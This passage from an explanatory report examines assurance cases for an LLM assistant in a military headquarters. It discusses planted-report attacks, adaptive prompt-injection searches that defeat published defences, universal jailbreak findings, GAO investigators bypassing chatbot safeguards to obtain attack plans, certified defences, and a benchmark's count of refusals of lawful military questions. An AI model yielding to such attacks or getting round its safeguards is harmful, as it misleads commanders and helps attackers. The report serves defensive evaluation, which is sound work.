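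Less obviously, the multiplication assumes that a report which gets past the input controls is no more likely than any other to fool the model. But the controls may stop mostly crude forgeries, which would not have fooled the model anyway. In the worst case, every report that can fool the model also gets past the controls. The controls then do not lower the monthly chance, which is about 19 per cent, almost twice the limit.

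In that case, all six sub-claims could be true while the top goal was false. The author should therefore aim this defeater at the strategy that joins them. SCSC's rules treat the support that several goals jointly give to another as indivisible, so a challenge to it has to go through a strategy.

To respond to its defeaters, the invented headquarters can remove the liaison officer's right to add documents, which closes that route and defeats the challenge. It can also test the operators again without warning them. The established news site is harder to deal with, because no technical check can detect in advance that an honest source will lie. If the input controls cannot stop such a site, the headquarters has to show that officers notice nine in ten corrupted rankings instead of four in five, or ask the risk owner to accept a higher limit. The possible backdoor will probably remain as a recorded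 doubt. Someone has to judge how much the remaining doubts should reduce confidence in the top goal, because the diagram can't be used to work this out.

### The closest published precedents

Two 2024 papers by researchers at the Munich institute fortiss and IBM Research Europe come close to a case of this kind. In their paper on robustness and the EU's AI Act, Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues start with guardrails, which are the filters, rules and training measures meant to stop harmful inputs or outputs. They sort these into five layers according to where they act, and add a sixth, called reasoning and reporting, for managing the other five over time. They treat assurance cases as a fundamental part of the sixth layer.

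| Layer | Measures in it | Related claim in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Interface before input | Access controls, CAPTCHAs, length limits, warnings | None: the enemy publishes reports and never logs in |
| Detection of hostile input | Input filters, system instructions, a second model that judges prompts | Inputs |
| The model itself | Adversarial training, unlearning, training on human feedback | Model and guardrails |
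| Detection of unintended output | Keyword filters, human review, a second model that judges answers | Model and guardrails |
| Use of the output | Confidence levels, user education, tools to verify an answer | Operator |
| Reasoning and reporting | Evaluation of guardrails over time, early warnings, incident reports | Monitoring |

The researchers draw these layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack succeeds only if there is a hole in its path through every slice. The invented case relies on the same idea, and the defeater for its strategy is the doubt that the holes may line up more often than chance would predict. None of the layers covers the supply chain, which is a serious omission for a military system.

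The paper then sketches two cases in GSN. One concerns an LLM that translates and writes computer code. The top goal of this case is that the system is robust to attack, and the argument divides possible vulnerabilities by programming context. The evidence includes tests that translated code still does what the original did, and software libraries that check for known flaws such as SQL injection. A counterclaim is that attackers may exploit a switch of context, or find complex edge cases that the guardrails do not fully cover.

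The other case, which concerns ordinary language, separates attacks people write by hand, such as jailbreaks, from those a program generates by optimising the wording against a model. The defences include filters for risky character sets and high-perplexity text, and software that paraphrases suspicious inputs before they reach the model.

An assurance case is easier to make for code than for a summary, because developers can run a program and check what it does. The headquarters assistant is therefore closer to the ordinary-language case, but the defences in that case suit it poorly. Checks for odd characters or abnormal perplexity would miss a planted news story in good English. Paraphrasing may break up a string of words that an optimiser found, but it would preserve a false statement about a bridge.

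Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed, and they judge the strength of a case by how well the system deals with them. Military authors could usefully adopt this attitude, but the paper's direct relevance is more limited. It covers only pretrained models used without further training, so a headquarters that fine-tuned its assistant on its own documents would need new evidence. Its setting is civilian, since the AI Act exempts purely military systems, and the researchers had not yet evaluated their approach.

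The companion paper, *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024), links test results to the claims that depend on them. It uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that a computer can search. One part of the ontology describes attacks and defences, and the other describes claims and evidence. An example entry gives an attack success rate of 0.5 for a prompt that uses Chinese and English characters to extract hidden instructions from Meta's Llama 2, and records the characters the attack requires. A claim about resistance to extraction can then refer to that rate directly, and an engineer can find every claim that relies on it.

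Such a link would help the invented headquarters. If a new kind of attack raised the success rate against the model from 0.7 to 2 per cent, the chance of a bad decision in a month would rise from 10 to about 26 per cent. If the figures were in a searchable store, software could alert the risk owner the same day, so the headquarters would not have to rely on somebody remembering that the claim depended on figures in a filed report.

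In the paper's code-translation case, which it calls a toy example, an LLM translates a factorial function from C++ to Python. The claims concern a perplexity filter on the input and two checks on the output, one for injected code and one for missing checks on user input. The paper does not come close to covering a military decision-support system. The researchers describe their work as in progress, and people still have to enter the arguments and attacks by hand.

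A follow-up paper, *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025), translates the rules of the GSN standard into an ontology with 468 assertions and 58 logical rules. An engineer can query it to find which goals the defeater "Jailbreak" affects, or which items of evidence are more than 180 days old. When an assumption is found to be invalid, the goals that depend on it become invalid too, but a valid element does not automatically make the elements connected to it valid. This asymmetry is sensible because one false premise can ruin an argument, and even many true premises may not be enough to prove it.

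The software doesn't check whether the statements in the boxes are true or meaningful, so a well-structured case full of false claims would pass. The researchers tested the logic of the ontology and the queries it supports. None of the three papers reports a trial on a deployed LLM.

### What other templates add

The 2024 papers cite AMLAS, guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS provides an argument pattern for each stage of work on a machine-learned component, from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. Its treatment of data would strengthen the supply-chain claim in the invented case, where the evidence is largely the supplier's own assurances. But AMLAS suits a developer who controls the training. A headquarters that buys a commercial LLM would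 have to get most of the evidence AMLAS calls for from the supplier, who may refuse to provide it.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, also from York, is broader in scope. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument covers the whole system in its setting, including systems built on general-purpose models, and addresses safety together with other ethical concerns. In the invented case, it would encourage the authors to ask who suffers when the officer chooses a worse course of action. Under the limit of one in ten, a delayed convoy and a strike on the wrong building count as the same kind of failure, so a risk owner should probably set separate limits for them.

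*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to arguing the claim about the model and its guardrails. In its example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant does not help novices cause large-scale harm. Testers try to make the assistant answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they get through as they spend more time. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to estimate expected harm from these results and from estimates of how long would-be attackers are willing to persist. The developer releases the assistant only if expected harm is below a threshold, continues testing afterwards, and fixes or restricts the assistant before the risk rises above that threshold.

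Their case also contains claims about the quality of the test that are missing from the invented case. The test requests must represent what real attackers would ask. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in service. The testers must be more competent on average than the attackers, with competitive resources and good incentives. The model must behave in the test as it will in use. The headquarters needs a version of each claim to support its figure of 7 in 1,000, because without them the figure describes only what happened in the test.

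The claim about the testers is the hardest to transfer. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a developer can plausibly hire better testers than that. A headquarters would struggle to show that its testers are better than a hostile state's intelligence service. Time is also a weaker deterrent to a state, which can pay specialists to work on one attack for a year. The example allows the developer a month to correct a growing risk, a period its authors chose arbitrarily, but a headquarters in the middle of a campaign may have only hours.

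Lee and colleagues take a more general approach. They reviewed 112 studies and found the same weaknesses in many of them. Claims that a system is "no worse than" something often don't define the comparison. Many cases don't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is, and no more than a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring and management after deployment. Lee and colleagues propose a template that requires authors to state the threshold or comparison they use, the quality criteria for their evidence, and the changes that call for a new check. The invented case has a threshold, but it gives no date for its evidence and lists no such changes, so it would not meet these requirements.

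Lee and colleagues also distinguish limits enforced by outside controls from limits that depend on the model's own behaviour. The invented assistant cannot issue orders because it has no connection for sending them, which an inspector can confirm by examining the network. Whether the model ignores an instruction hidden in a report depends partly on its training, so the headquarters needs evidence from attacks. Authors should rely on enforced limits wherever they can, since these are much easier to check.

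The template also includes the marginal claim, which compares a system with an alternative instead of setting an absolute limit. The invented headquarters might claim that planted reports mislead its staff no more often with the assistant than without it. This is closer to the commander's real choice, because without the assistant a tired staff would read only some of the 500 reports. To support the claim, though, the headquarters would have to measure how often planted reports mislead staff who work without the assistant, and commands may well have no such figure.

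*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the template written most directly for defence. It comes from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. Its top claim is that a system, used within set limits, will do what it is meant to do and will not create unacceptable risks at any stage of its life. Adversarial robustness would be one of several branches of the argument, which a programme would prepare, establish and then maintain.

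The framework's main contribution is to bring separate reviews together. Kapusta and colleagues describe how penetration testers may look only for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither checks what a deceptive input could do to the model, so the system can pass both reviews and still be vulnerable to one. In the invented headquarters, the security team might approve the network and the intelligence staff might approve the sources, with nobody responsible for checking whether the summary keeps the source grades. A single argument would show that gap as a goal with no support beneath it.

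The framework describes a process and leaves the details to each programme. It sets no acceptable level of risk, assigns no specific roles and includes no worked case, and it defers templates and examples to future work. None of the works described here contains an assurance case for an LLM that an armed force has deployed. Such a case would list the system's known weaknesses, so a command that had written one would have good reason to keep it secret.

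## What can adversarial testing show, and what can it not?

In the invented case, the claim about the assistant's model rests on one test, in which 14 of 2,000 doctored reports changed the ranking. In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make a system fail, and such tests are the main evidence for most claims that an LLM is robust. One successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that it is robust, and their value depends on who attacked, how hard they tried and whether they could learn from earlier failures.

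### Ways to attack a model in a test

The cheapest method is a fixed attack set, a list of prompts or doctored documents that testers have collected beforehand. Because every system faces the same list, engineers can compare two versions of a model, or check overnight that an update has not brought back an old weakness. For this reason, OpenAI tests its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. But developers may have trained the model on the same attacks or similar ones, so a good score may show only that it has learned to handle the attacks on the list.

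In automated search, a program writes the attacks. A simple program combines known tricks at random. A stronger one uses a second LLM to read the target's answer, revise the attack and try again, sometimes hundreds of times. The search needs a measure of how close each attempt came to success, and it will exploit any flaw in that measure.

Expert red teams are groups of specialists who attack a system with its owner's consent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes this as continuing work not tied to a single launch. Experts can find weaknesses that nobody has listed before, but they are scarce and expensive, and another team might get a different result.

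In January 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced the results of a crowdsourced pilot in military medicine, which it ran with the non-profit organisation Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three LLMs in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. A clinician can recognise a dangerous omission in a patient's notes that a security specialist would miss, and intelligence officers could do the same for a summary of reports. But the 800 findings cannot be turned into a rate without knowing how many attempts produced them. Clinicians looking for faults also cannot stand in for a hostile intelligence service.

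An attack is adaptive when the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence and revises it until it works or the attacker gives up. Both programs and people can do this. For an assurance case, it matters more whether the testers adapted their attacks to the defence than whether they were human.

### What the test record must state

An attack success rate means little without an account of how the testers obtained it. The record of the invented test might contain these entries:

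| Item | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Testers could place reports in the feed, but did not know how the system instructs the model |
| Budget | 2,000 doctored reports, each sent once; two testers for three weeks |
| Scoring | Success means that the ranking differs from the one the assistant gave that day without the planted report |
| System version | Named version of the model at full precision, with its usual instructions; input controls switched off |
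| Cost to legitimate work | In a separate trial, the input controls held back 4 per cent of genuine reports |

A reviewer could object that the testers were weaker than the enemy they represented. According to the threat model, the enemy knows roughly how the system instructs the model, but the testers lacked that knowledge. The record also does not cover a compressed version of the model.

The scoring can mistake chance for a successful attack, because an LLM can give different answers to the same input and so change the ranking when nobody has attacked. If this happens in 0.5 per cent of runs, about 10 of the 14 successes could be due to chance. The testers need a control in which they run the same genuine reports twice and count how often the ranking changes. The score also misses an attack that removes an important caveat but doesn't change the ranking.

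Software that scores attacks can be fooled too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve defences, describes an attacking program that learned to repeat a phrase many times because repetition raised its score. The high score was not useful for judging the defence. The team checked its successful attacks by hand for this reason. Testers at a headquarters should likewise have officers read at least a sample of the summaries.

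The last entry, the effect on legitimate work, is easy to leave out because it makes the defence look worse. The controls in the invented example stop about half of the enemy's five reports a day, but they also hold back 4 per cent of genuine reports, or about 20 a day. A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a reviewer needs both figures to tell a good defence from one that has merely made the assistant less useful.

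### What the numbers support

The attack success rate in the invented test is 14/2,000, or 0.7 per cent. A repeat of the test would probably give a slightly different rate, so the record should also include an upper bound. The 95 per cent upper bound is about 1.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce 14 or fewer successful attacks less than one time in twenty.

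This reveals a mistake in the invented case. The claim is that no more than 7 in 1,000 planted reports would change the ranking, but the test found exactly 7 in 1,000, so the true rate could easily be higher. If it were 11 in 1,000 and the other figures stayed the same, the chance of a bad decision in thirty days would rise from 10 to about 15 per cent, which is over the limit the risk owner accepted.

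Suppose instead that the testers had made 3,000 attempts and none had worked. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.1 per cent per attempt.

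That sounds reassuring until one considers how often the enemy can try. With 1,000 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.63

The model can therefore get a perfect score in the test even when an enemy will probably succeed at least once. The headquarters can use the same formula to work out how large a test it needs. For the model alone to keep the chance of any success in 150 attempts below one in ten, the success rate per attempt must be under about 0.07 per cent. To support that with 95 per cent confidence, the testers would need about 4,300 attempts without a success, or about 6,800 if one attempt succeeded. Either number is feasible with automated testing.

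### Why the bound fails against an enemy who learns

These calculations assume that the enemy and the testers draw their attacks at random from the same set. The testers estimate the average success rate across that set, but the enemy is looking for the most effective attack and may also have attacks outside it.

An attack success rate of 0.1 per cent can mean that every wording works one time in a thousand, or that one wording in a thousand works every time. A test that sends each wording once cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters because in the second case, an enemy who practises on an identical copy of the system has an even chance of finding a wording that works within about 700 tries, and then needs to send the headquarters only one report containing it. More testing with the same kinds of attack would give a tighter estimate of the average, but would not show how well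 the best attack works.

The invented test could include such an attack without the overall success rate revealing it. Suppose its 2,000 reports were 50 variations on each of 40 stories, and all 14 successes came from one story. The success rate for that story is 28 per cent. If the enemy used that story for all five reports on a single day, and there were no safeguard other than the model, the chance of changing the ranking that day would be about 81 per cent.

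Nasr and colleagues measured how large this gap can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked defences published by others, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Every attack followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some text, scores the result and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones.

The researchers ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, which measure how a change in the input would affect the model's output, but the researchers tried it on only one defence. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on its successes. The third was a search in which one LLM rewrote earlier attempts and another graded them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

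| Type of defence | How it works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Marks which text to trust, repeats the user's request, or adds an optimised warning | Over 95 per cent success against all three defences |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of earlier attacks | 96 per cent or more against all three defences |
| Filters | A separate model flags suspicious text | Over 90 per cent against three filters, 71 per cent against the fourth |
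| Hidden checks | Looks for signs that outside text has redirected the model | One defence bypassed in every case; 76 per cent against the other, or 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked |

A standard injection template had a success rate of 0 per cent against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. The experiment used 80 scenarios, and by the rule of three, no successes in 80 attempts would give an upper bound of just under 4 per cent on the attack's success rate. That calculation would be correct, but the bound would apply only to the template.

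In the competition, where people wrote the attacks, the success rate per submission would also be a poor guide to what the best participant could do. Only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini when it was protected by a defence that repeats the user's request. Yet at least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the researchers also gave to the search program, which succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The low rate per submission mostly reflects how many beginners took part and how often they tried.

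Some of the defences also made models much worse at ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of these tasks with no defence and only 39 per cent with either of two filters. The instructions generally reduced performance less, but Nasr and colleagues found that they left the model no better protected than it was with no defence.

These figures may not apply directly to a headquarters. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a large computing budget, and the search program could see a filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally could not. In most of the injection tests, the attacker was trying to make an AI agent take an action, such as sending an email, and so knew at once whether an attempt had worked. The enemy in the invented case cannot see the assistant's answers, so it would find the loop much harder to run.

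But that enemy has a similar model and several months to run the loop on it. In the scenarios that the search program broke, it needed a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. The headquarters could reasonably argue that an attack tuned on one system will be less effective against another. It would then have to measure that difference by having testers develop attacks on a similar model and try the best ones on the assistant.

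### Gains and failures in 2026

Developers have made some systems much harder to attack, mainly by jailbreaking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, with a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. In its account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement on the same measure, though OpenAI designed the tests and ran them on its own product.

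As an outside comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four leading models, run in July for the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as invented personas, text encodings and forged earlier conversation, and combined them in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways that experts chose. They tried these combinations on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one field.

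Random combination produced 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. With expert guidance, the totals were 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, estimates that finding one for either of those two models would cost at least $14,000.

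The test is much better at exposing weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent by the rule of three, so as many as 300,000 combinations might be universal jailbreaks. The researchers also left out every method that revises an attack in response to the target's answers. In February the UK AI Security Institute had published one such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it says automatically produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

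The choice of test can greatly affect the verdict, as results for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, show. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it using fixed combinations. The UK AI Security Institute's expert red team found one that drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak also worked over several turns when the model acted as an agent. OpenAI may have changed its safeguards between the two tests, so the results do not strictly contradict each other.

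The results were apparently similar for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with a model) reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced those attacks and took measures against them. It is good that the jailbreaks were found before launch, but since every round found some, there is little reason to expect that another round would find none.

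Protection also varies within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes in other harmful categories. He attributes the improvement in safeguards to effort and investment, and says that models do not become safer just by becoming more capable. This is a problem for a headquarters, because developers have invested in stopping requests about pathogens and hacking but have had much less reason to protect a summary of patrol reports against a planted story. A command that wants evidence about this kind of attack will probably have to pay for the tests.

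### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, posed as customers of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and tried to obtain plans for attacks, as an ordinary attacker might. GAO's report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, is dated 16 October 2026, and GAO released it on 18 November.

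The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving an explosive device and mass casualties, and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms applied safeguards, which included refusals, deleted information and suspended accounts. The investigators bypassed these with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It withheld the prompts and did not disclose which platform produced which plan.

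IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one date proposed in the plans did not match any scheduled event and that some maps were inaccurate. Anthropic objected that GAO had not compared the results with what a person could find without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). This is a fair objection to any claim about how much the chatbots add to the danger, but it does not affect the finding that the safeguards failed to stop a persistent user.

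According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the work covered one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support a comparison between platforms. Four successes on four platforms therefore do not establish a success rate of 100 per cent. The test shows that such attacks were possible in the spring, with techniques already in circulation.

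A test record can mislead if it counts each prompt as a separate attempt. GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. FedScoop reports that the company's representatives classed about a third of the results as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful. Counted by prompt, the safeguards worked almost perfectly. But the investigators could ask again, change the wording and piece together the answers, and their campaign as a whole succeeded.

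OpenAI's response raises the same issue. IBTimes UK says the company reran the requests behind 325 responses, this time on Astra, which generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. If those three were all it found among the 325, the original model's failure rate was below 1 per cent, even though the attacker succeeded. OpenAI ran the replay itself, using fixed prompts that investigators had written for an older model. An investigator facing Astra would have changed the prompts after the first refusal.

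The attackers in GAO's test were the users, so the results concern misuse and bear only indirectly on corrupted advice. They do suggest that a headquarters should tell the risk owner how often a whole campaign succeeds, because an enemy who plants 150 reports is also running a campaign.

### A benchmark built on military doctrine

Few public tests use military material. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) made one, *ARMOR 2025*, at Virginia Tech and presented it at a military communications conference in Bath in May 2026. It has 519 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories, including civilians on the battlefield, weapons control and the treatment of detainees. The questions come from the Pentagon's Law of War manual, training material on the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation.

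The researchers had Claude, GPT and Gemini models write questions from the text of each rule, then checked the questions by hand. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what mainly limits the attack. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the unit must take feasible precautions.

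Johns and colleagues say they tested 21 models, though their table of scores lists 20. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 shared the highest average accuracy, 95.4 per cent, and Mistral 7B had the lowest, 81.1 per cent. Most models did worse on questions that called for moral judgement than on those with a clearly stated rule. Many of the models are small because the researchers wanted systems that could run on equipment in the field, and none is among the leading models of late 2026. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models a headquarters could buy today would perform.

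Refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine questions, or 1.7 per cent, DeepSeek R1 refused seven, and Llama 3 8B and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six each. Most of the models refused none. The researchers found that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of the refusals, even though the questions were lawful and ordinary for a soldier. A headquarters could use this part of the benchmark to fill in the last entry of its test record, because it measures how often safeguards block legitimate military questions.

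The accuracy scores are not evidence of resistance to attack. Every question supplies true facts and tests whether the model can identify the rule that applies. An enemy would falsify the facts instead. Suppose the invented assistant receives a planted report that everyone has left a village. Even a model with a perfect score could apply the rule on proportionality correctly to the false report and recommend a strike on a village still full of people. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover deception by an adversary, and that a high score does not make a model ready for autonomous use.

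They also propose requiring models to pass the benchmark before defence agencies can buy them. Officials could reasonably use it to reject a model that does not know the law, but they should not treat a pass as evidence of robustness. With some additional work, testers could adapt the benchmark to measure robustness by placing a false report or a hidden instruction beside each question and recording how many correct answers become wrong.

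### From a rate to a claim about effort

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing cannot prove a defence robust, and that the best possible result is that a determined attempt to break it fails. An assurance case can use such a failure if its claim describes the attempt. For example, the claim could be that a named team, with stated access and time, found no attack that worked more often than a given rate. This is better than "The attack success rate is below 0.7 per cent", which makes it easy to forget who was attacking. Hours of expert work and dollars per jailbreak, the measures that the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI use, fit this form of claim well.

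For the invented headquarters, suppose that six specialists spend eight weeks with a similar model and full knowledge of the assistant's instructions. They try thousands of wordings and choose the one that works best. Its score during the search will probably flatter it, since the winner among thousands is partly lucky, so they try it again on 200 fresh sets of reports. It changes the ranking in 12 of them, or 6 per cent. If the enemy uses this attack for a month, and the input controls and the officer perform as the case claims, the chance of at least one bad decision is

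1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.2)^150 ≈ 0.59

The fixed set of 2,000 reports gave a figure of 10 per cent for the same assistant. The higher figure is more useful to the risk owner because it applies to an enemy who prepares. It is still a lower limit on what a better team might achieve. The record should include the attacks that failed so that the next team doesn't have to start again.

Changing the system so that fewer attacks are possible would help the headquarters more than further testing. Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences because most of their attacks were bound to fail against it. In systems built this way, the software fixes which actions to take before the model reads any outside text, so nothing in that text can add an action. Such designs suit only a limited range of tasks, but where they apply, the headquarters can base its argument on how the software works and does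 not have to show that its testers were as clever as the enemy.

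## Can robustness be guaranteed without relying on tests?

Testers can report only on the attacks they tried, so an assurance case would be stronger if some of its claims also held against attacks nobody has thought of. To support such claims, some researchers prove mathematically that a change to the input below a certain size cannot alter a model's answer. Others design the rest of the system so that hostile text cannot cause a harmful action, even if it fools the model completely.

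### Proof by adding noise

The best-known mathematical method, randomized smoothing, comes from image recognition. Others had proposed it earlier, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much it guarantees in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A program makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. A classifier labels each copy, and the program returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this label, not the one the classifier would give the original image.

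An attacker who changes the image slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old cloud and the new one mostly overlap, so the vote cannot move far. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority label stays the same for every change smaller than the certified radius:

*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and *p*₂ is the share that get the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

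To take an invented case, suppose a classifier must decide whether an aerial photograph shows a truck. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5. The classifier labels 930 of 1,000 noisy copies "truck", which after a cautious allowance for sampling error means a true share of at least about 90 per cent. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

An attacker could use up this allowance by changing one pixel by 0.64 or 100 pixels by 0.064 each. The 0.64 limit comes from the worst classifier consistent with the votes. For that classifier, a change of size *d* lowers the winning share from 1.28 standard deviations to 1.28 − *d*/0.5, so the share falls to one half when *d* reaches 0.64.

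This calculation does not involve an attack, and its result holds for a classifier of any size and against any method of choosing the change. However, smoothing reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67 per cent. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12 and 44 per cent. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples for each input, which is impractical for a large model.

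### From pixels to words

Text needs a different kind of noise from images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter but a word can't be changed by a small amount. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) changes characters at random to defend against jailbreaks in which a program adds a string of near-gibberish to a forbidden request. Robey, Wong and colleagues found that randomly changing 10 per cent of the string's characters could cut the attack success rate below 1 per cent. SmoothLLM therefore sends several altered copies of a prompt to the model, takes a vote on whether the answers are harmful, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

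Its certificate assumes that the attack always fails once at least a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that the success rate declines gradually instead of dropping to zero. In one of their fitted curves, for Llama 2, the rate is about 4 per cent after six changed characters and levels off at 1.3 per cent. They offer a weaker certificate that allows a small share of altered attacks to succeed. In their worked example, an organisation accepts a 5 per cent success rate after six changes, and a vote over ten copies then blocks the attack at least 95 per cent of the time.

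This is more realistic, but the 5 per cent figure comes from measuring known attacks, so the guarantee still depends on tests. The threat model also excludes an attacker who adapts to the altered copies.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, avoided this dependence with a method called erase-and-check. It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and passes each shortened version to a safety filter. If the filter flags any version, the method rejects the whole prompt. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a request that the filter would have caught, one of the shortened versions must be the original request, so the filter still catches it. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method certified 92 per cent of harmful prompts and correctly passed 97 per cent of safe ones.

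That guarantee takes little computation when the attacker can only add text at the end, since 20 added tokens require 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere in the prompt, the method has to check every combination of tokens that might have been added. A 100-token prompt with up to three added tokens requires 166,751 checks.

Kumar and colleagues did not certify against the opposite error, in which an attacker gets a safe prompt rejected, because a chatbot's user has little reason to want that. An enemy at war does have a reason, and if a feed collects readers' comments along with a news story, the enemy could add a comment that makes the filter block a true report.

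Later work has mostly tried to make the certificates larger or easier to compute. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths over words and aims to reduce computation, while *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses voting defences in general and works with closed models. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy and train the model to cope with the gaps. They report that the success rate of gibberish attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests.

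However, Cheng and colleagues' printed condition for granting a certificate looks too lenient. Suppose that 51 per cent of the copies give the right verdict, and that each token is visible in half of the copies. The printed condition would certify the verdict against a change to any one token. But if that change flipped the verdict on every copy that shows the token, the share of right verdicts could fall to 1 per cent. An assurance case that relies on a proof needs somebody independent to check it, just as it would for a test.

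### Why a limit on edits misses a change of meaning

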